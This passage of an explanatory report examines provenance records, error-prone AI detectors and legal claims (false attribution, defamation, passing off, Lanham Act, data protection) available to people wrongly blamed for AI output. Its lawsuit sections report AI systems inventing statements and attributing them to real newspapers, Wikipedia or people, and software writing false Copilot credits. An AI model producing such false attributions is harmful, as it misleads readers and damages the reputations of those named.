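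Privacy is a more serious objection for individuals. A camera's record of when and where a picture was taken could endanger a photographer at a banned protest, or the people in the photograph. C2PA allows an editor to remove some statements before publication, but readers then have less to check. Prompts can be private too. In LeeYouk's study, 13 of the 15 creators were comfortable sharing prompts and chat logs, but seven worried that others would reuse them, and the prompts weren't from their own projects. Readers seldom need these details to place blame correctly. The statement "Dayfeed's AI widened this photograph" clears Ellery without revealing a prompt or a location.

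Detailed records can also be false. One of LeeYouk's tasks came with no original image and no chat log. Nine creators attached an image anyway, and three attached links to chats, all of which belonged to other tasks. LeeYouk found no proof of intent to deceive, but the records would have looked like careful documentation to a viewer who opened them. The false Copilot credits in programmers' commits show that software can write false records too. A signature on such a record would prove only who had signed it.

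Detectors can't reliably catch these errors. Suppose a newspaper checks 1,000 photographs, of which 50 contain AI edits. (The 50 is invented.) In LeeYouk's test with partly edited pictures, the detector caught 35% of the edited ones and wrongly flagged 6% of the real ones. At those rates it would flag

50 × 0.35 ≈ 18 edited pictures and 950 × 0.06 = 57 real ones.

About three quarters of the flagged pictures would be real, each with a photographer's name under it. LeeYouk acknowledges that the prototype doesn't adequately protect people from false flags or repair the damage. It proposes that future systems separate creators' statements, signed records, detector estimates and independently reviewed corrections. If Dayfeed did this, a reader who saw a flag on Ellery's original photograph would know that the flag came from a detector, and could find his signed file and any correction in the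 same place.

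## What can a wrongly blamed person do in law?

AI labelling laws set duties for companies, but a reporter whose reputation has suffered needs a legal claim of their own. Most of these claims are much older than AI, and their strength depends on where the AI output appears. English and US law offer Joan Pike much more if Dayfeed prints an invented AI summary under her byline than if it puts a tasteless AI poll beside her article. The byline attributes the summary to her. Some readers will assume she wrote the poll too, but the page doesn't name its author.

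### How courts read a page with several parts

Anne Charleston and Ian Smith, who played a married couple in the Australian soap opera *Neighbours*, sued the publisher of the News of the World over digitally manipulated photographs (summarised in 5RB's *Charleston & Smith v News Group Newspapers Ltd*). The photographs showed the actors' faces on the bodies of people in pornographic poses, under a suggestive headline. The article explained that the makers of a computer game had produced the images without the actors' knowledge.

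The actors argued that many people read only headlines and look at pictures. In 1995 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, rejected the argument. According to The Independent's *Charleston and another v News Group Newspapers Ltd*, a publication has a single meaning in libel, which is what a reasonable reader would understand from the whole of it. *Charleston and Another v News Group Newspapers Ltd and Another* records that Lord Bridge found it "quite unacceptable" to base a claim on the headline and photographs alone. But he added that the effect of the correcting text depends partly on how the publisher has laid out the page. Lord Nicholls warned that readers might not notice correcting words hidden further down.

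*Charleston* helps a company that publishes an AI item with a small label. In the earlier invented example, 5,600 of 10,000 readers missed a poll's label and thought the publisher had made the poll. A libel court would ask what one imaginary reader would think after reading everything, probably including a legible label, rather than count the readers who missed it. A notice that appears only when someone taps "See more" is a weaker defence, because it resembles Lord Nicholls's tucked-away words. The Court of Appeal was also strict about corrections in *Mark v Associated Newspapers Limited* (2002), where it held that a publisher who repeats an allegation and then dispels it escapes liability only in the clearest cases, because "mud sticks".

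Three years after *Charleston*, the politician Alan Clark won a case about a false byline. Clark was well known for his published diaries, and the London Evening Standard ran a weekly parody called "Alan Clark's Secret Election Diary", with his photograph next to the heading. A short introduction under the heading said that Peter Bradshaw was imagining how Clark might have recorded events. According to The Independent, it printed Bradshaw's name in capitals.

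The judge, Mr Justice Lightman, still found both false attribution of authorship and passing off, which roughly means trading on someone else's reputation by misleading the public. *Alan Kenneth McKenzie Clark v Associated Newspapers Ltd* explains that the test he used for passing off was whether the column had misled a substantial number of readers for more than a moment. It was no defence that more careful readers would have avoided the mistake. The newspaper could continue the parody if it made clear that Clark wasn't the author, according to The Irish Times' *Clark wins case over spoof diary using his name*.

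On this approach, the 5,600 mistaken readers matter a great deal. If Bradshaw's name in capitals didn't correct the false impression given by the heading, "Insights from AI" in small type is unlikely to correct the one given by an AI summary under Pike's byline. But *Clark* is much less help against a poll in a separate box, because Microsoft put the reporter's name only on the reporter's own article, whereas the Standard had put Clark's name and face above words he hadn't written.

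### A headline beside the wrong man

A 2026 case comes closer to harm caused by page layout. In June 2023 the Daily Mail printed the headline "Labour repays £100,000 to 'sex harassment' donor" above two photographs of Dale Vince, a Labour donor. The headline referred to another man, Davide Serra. The caption named Vince, and the article clearly distinguished the two men. A night editor had combined two stories to save space.

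Vince sued for libel. While that claim was pending, he also sued under the UK GDPR, a data protection law that requires organisations to use personal data fairly. The libel claim failed in July 2024 because of *Charleston*, but in July 2026 the Court of Appeal decided the data protection claim in his favour. Sir Geoffrey Vos (2026), in *Dale Vince v. Associated Newspapers Limited*, held that the headline and photographs together would have misled "many casual readers", whether or not they were inaccurate in libel law's sense. Neither side could find an earlier case in the UK or elsewhere in Europe where such a claim had succeeded.

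A person who loses in libel because the law assumes that the ordinary reader reads everything can now win in data protection, where it matters that real readers don't. Sutherland (2026), in *Case Law*, argues that the decision risks undercutting the balance that defamation law has struck between reputation and free expression. That objection is serious when a newspaper has made an honest choice about layout, but weaker for an automated poll, because removing one takes nothing away from anyone's journalism.

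However, the ruling may not extend to AI items on an aggregator. Vos declined to set a general test of fairness and relied heavily on the Editors' Code, a set of press standards that require newspapers and magazines to take care not to publish misleading information or images. A court might not hold a technology company to those standards. CMS's *Court of Appeal opens new data protection remedy against misleading headlines* also notes that there may be a further appeal.

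Compensation is uncertain too. Vince proved a financial loss of £903.50 in solicitors' costs for getting a copy of the page taken down, and the Court of Appeal left open whether he could recover anything for distress or damage to his reputation. The Supreme Court is considering a case about police officers' pension statements sent to old addresses, which raises the question of whether data protection claims must reach a threshold of seriousness. The UK Supreme Court's *Michael Farley and 431 others (Respondents) v Paymaster (1836) Limited* (2026) listed the case as awaiting judgment in October. A threshold could rule out many claims by people whose only complaint is a few unpleasant comments.

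### What each claim requires

The table compares the main claims. The last two columns are estimates of how well each would work, not results from decided AI cases.

| Claim | What the person must prove | AI text under their name | AI item beside their work |
|---|---|---|---|
| False attribution (UK) | Someone issued a work to the public with a false statement, express or implied, that they were its author | Strong | Weak, unless the layout implies that they wrote it |
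| Defamation (England) | The publication referred to them and lowered their reputation, causing serious harm | Possible, if the text discredits its supposed author | Weak |
| Passing off (England) | They have a reputation that attracts customers, and a misleading presentation damaged it | Possible for a known writer or an outlet | Weak for most reporters, better for an outlet |
| False designation of origin (US) | Someone used their name in commerce in a way likely to confuse people about origin, connection or approval | Possible, especially for outlets | Depends on whether readers think they approved it |
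| Unfair use of personal data (UK) | An organisation used their data unfairly and caused damage | Possible | Possible, but untested for AI items |

Section 84 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 allows a claim for false attribution. This is the most natural claim for Pike over the summary, because she needn't own any copyright or be well known. The section also covers a business that knowingly presents an altered artistic work as the artist's unaltered one. Tom Ellery could use that rule against Dayfeed for adding empty shelves to his photograph and leaving his credit on it.

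The claim has weak points even when the text carries a person's name. A four-word headline or a one-question poll may be too short to count as a literary work. Section 84 protects people against false attribution of a "work", and it is unclear whether a court would treat text that no human wrote as one. These problems are smaller for a long AI summary than for a headline.

Defamation law fits these cases less well because the faulty item usually isn't about the reporter. The complaint is that readers thought the reporter had written something stupid or cruel. A false byline can imply this, but a poll in its own box probably doesn't when the court reads its label together with the article. In England the reporter also has to show serious harm, such as lost work, and a company that trades for profit has to show serious financial loss.

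Passing off suits people and organisations whose names sell things. Clark's diaries had a large readership, and a false diary could damage that market. A staff reporter may be highly respected by colleagues but have no customers who buy anything because of the byline. The BBC would have a stronger claim over Apple's false alerts, which appeared with the BBC's logo. English courts have said little about passing off by AI. Getty Images raised it against the image generator Stability AI, but according to Wiggin's *Media Law Update 2025*, the court did not rule on that claim. The court did find limited trade mark infringement where AI pictures had reproduced Getty's watermark.

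### Real names on AI text

False designation of origin is a claim under the Lanham Act, the main US trade mark law. News publishers have begun using it against AI companies that attribute invented text to them. Fourteen news organisations sued Cohere, alleging that its model produced made-up articles under their names. In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon refused to dismiss the claim, as Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025) and Thompson Coburn's *Cited and Indicted* report. She found the claim plausible, but the publishers still have to prove it.

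Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, makes a similar claim against the AI search company Perplexity. Loeb & Loeb's *Dow Jones and Company Inc. v. Perplexity AI Inc* (2025) describes allegations that Perplexity invented text and attributed it to Dow Jones's newspapers. Under the timetable in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Polk Failla extends discovery to Oct. 19, 2026* (2026), the parties had until October 19, 2026 to exchange expert evidence, and no ruling on the merits appears to have followed. The New York Times and CNN have also sued Perplexity over false attributions.

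Perplexity argues against The New York Times that merely citing a source doesn't suggest a connection with it, according to Bloomberg Government's *News Outlets’ Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat*. This is a good answer to a complaint about an accurate citation, but it is less convincing when the newspaper never published the claim attributed to it, because readers will take the falsehood to be the newspaper's own. Those readers may still understand that Perplexity wrote and published the summary. The publishers will need evidence of what readers thought, which research on AI summaries mostly lacks.

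Publishers with famous names can also sue for trade mark dilution, which protects a famous mark from uses that weaken or tarnish it, even if nobody is confused. In December 2025 a New York judge let a dilution claim against OpenAI proceed. Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* explains that the claim concerned famous marks on AI text that did not come from the marks' owner. Few individual reporters are famous enough to bring such a claim.

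The clearest case about individual writers is *Angwin v. Superhuman*, which the investigative journalist Julia Angwin filed in March 2026 on behalf of herself and others. Superhuman owns the writing tool Grammarly, whose "Expert Review" feature gave users AI feedback under the names of real authors and journalists. According to Bloomberg Government's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting ‘Expert’ Feedback* (2026), the complaint alleges that those writers hadn't known or consented. FindLaw reports that Angwin warned that users who followed "her" advice and got a bad grade could blame her.

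According to Top Class Actions (2026), Angwin relies mainly on the right of publicity, which lets people in some US states control commercial use of their names. This suits her case because she doesn't have to show that the advice was bad or that anyone blamed her. It probably wouldn't help a reporter much if their article appeared beside a faulty poll, since the platform uses the reporter's name to credit an article they did write. England has no general right of publicity, and the nearest equivalent there is passing off. The court doesn't yet seem to have ruled on the merits in *Angwin*.

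### Lawsuits over AI summaries

Most of the defamation cases come from people an AI falsely described, rather than people whose work appeared beside its output. These cases still matter to uninvolved authors because they test whether a company is liable for what its AI writes.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over AI Overviews that said the state's attorney general was suing it. According to the complaint, Google cited several sources, none of which contained that claim. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the case as stronger than most, because the company doesn't seem to be a public figure and has evidence of losses. One customer allegedly cancelled a $150,000 contract after reading the claims. In January 2026 a federal judge returned the case to state court because Google had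 missed a deadline. The judge did not decide whether Google was liable.

James Keene, a former FBI operative, alleges that Google said he was serving a life sentence, "according to Wikipedia". His complaint says the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. If the complaint is right, Google's AI made a false statement and wrongly attributed it to Wikipedia. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a federal judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026 and that Keene filed an amended complaint in October.

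Google's main argument against Keene was that ordinary users wouldn't take AI Overviews as fact because of the disclaimers, according to *Google* (Mealey's, 2026). The judge found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared. A similar argument had worked in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a 2025 case in Georgia. The evidence there showed that the person who received a false answer had seen warnings, and the court found that a reasonable reader wouldn't have believed the answer.

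In July, Judge Adams distinguished *Walters* and refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Starbuck, a conservative activist, complained of 22 false statements by Google's AI, including invented accusations of sexual assault. The judge put off considering the disclaimers until there was evidence of who had seen them. Starbuck had relied on the AI's own statement that it had given falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he couldn't call the AI unreliable and then trust its figure. The judge accepted the figure for now, because at this stage Delaware requires only that a claim be possible. The ruling is therefore poor evidence that Starbuck will win.

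Starbuck and Keene both have to prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. That is why they stress their earlier complaints to Google. A little-known reporter would usually have to prove only negligence. The Guardian's request that Microsoft keep such technology off its journalism could help show that Microsoft should have foreseen the problem, but not that it knew about this particular poll.

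In 2026, a Munich court went further than the US courts and granted two German publishers an injunction against Google, whose AI Overviews had falsely linked them to fraudulent schemes. The court held that the summaries were Google's own content and that users' ability to check the links didn't excuse the company. Google could be fined up to €250,000 for each violation (PPC Land, *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*). The company said it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, Reuters).

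### Does US platform immunity cover a platform's own AI?

In the US, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from many claims over other people's content. The law doesn't treat a website as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". If a reader posts a libel under an article, the injured person can normally sue the reader but not the website.

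An AI summary is different because the platform's own system writes the words. The law professor Eugene Volokh argues in *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany Allowing Liability Against Google AI* that Google could be liable for its AI's statements even though it wouldn't be for ordinary search results. This seems the better reading of section 230, at least when the AI invents the false claim. Liability is less clear when the AI accurately repeats a newspaper's libel, because the false information came from somebody else. If a summary quotes one sentence and invents the next, section 230 could protect Google for the quoted sentence only.

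In *Starbuck*, Google argued about publication, malice and damages, and accepted for the purposes of the motion that AI output could be defamatory. It didn't raise section 230 immunity, so Judge Adams didn't rule on it. Microsoft's poll would be hard to protect under section 230 because, although the Guardian supplied the article, nobody outside Microsoft is known to have supplied the question about how Lilie James died. Even if Microsoft had no immunity, the reporter would still have to prove a claim.

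### Would the Guardian's reporter win?

Probably not, on the facts that are public. Assuming that English law applied, the reporter's chances would be roughly as follows:

- **False attribution:** the poll had its own box and an AI label, and carried no byline. The reader who wanted the reporter sacked shows that someone drew the wrong conclusion, but a court would need to find that the page itself implied it.
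- **Defamation:** the poll didn't mention the reporter, and a few hostile comments are thin evidence of serious harm. The usual one-year time limit also ran out in October 2024.
- **Passing off:** the reporter would need a reputation with commercial value, and evidence that the page misled a substantial number of readers. The Guardian could show the first more easily than the reporter, but would have the same trouble with the second.
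- **Unfair use of personal data:** this is the reporter's best chance. The byline is personal data, and no reporter would expect Microsoft to put it beside a flippant question about a young woman's death.

The data protection claim would still be risky. Unlike the Daily Mail's headline, which appeared to accuse Vince of something, the poll didn't accuse the reporter of anything. The reporter would have to persuade a court that placing the byline next to the poll was misleading despite the label, and that Microsoft owed a duty of fairness like the one Vos drew from the Editors' Code. Microsoft's admission that the poll shouldn't have appeared there would help. The normal six-year time limit runs until October 2029.

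A Lanham Act claim in the US would also suit the newspaper better than the reporter. The Guardian could argue that a poll beside its article, on a page with its name, suggested that it had approved the poll. Microsoft would point to the label and its own branding. The Guardian might have a simpler claim if its licence barred Microsoft from adding such items, but the terms aren't public, and a breach wouldn't necessarily let the reporter sue.

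If Microsoft had instead placed the poll's question under the reporter's byline as though it were part of the article, *Clark* would be a strong precedent and a small AI label would be a poor defence. Even then, few reporters could afford to sue. The Evening Standard faced a legal bill of about £250,000 after losing to Clark, according to The Independent, and a reporter who sued and lost could also face a large bill.
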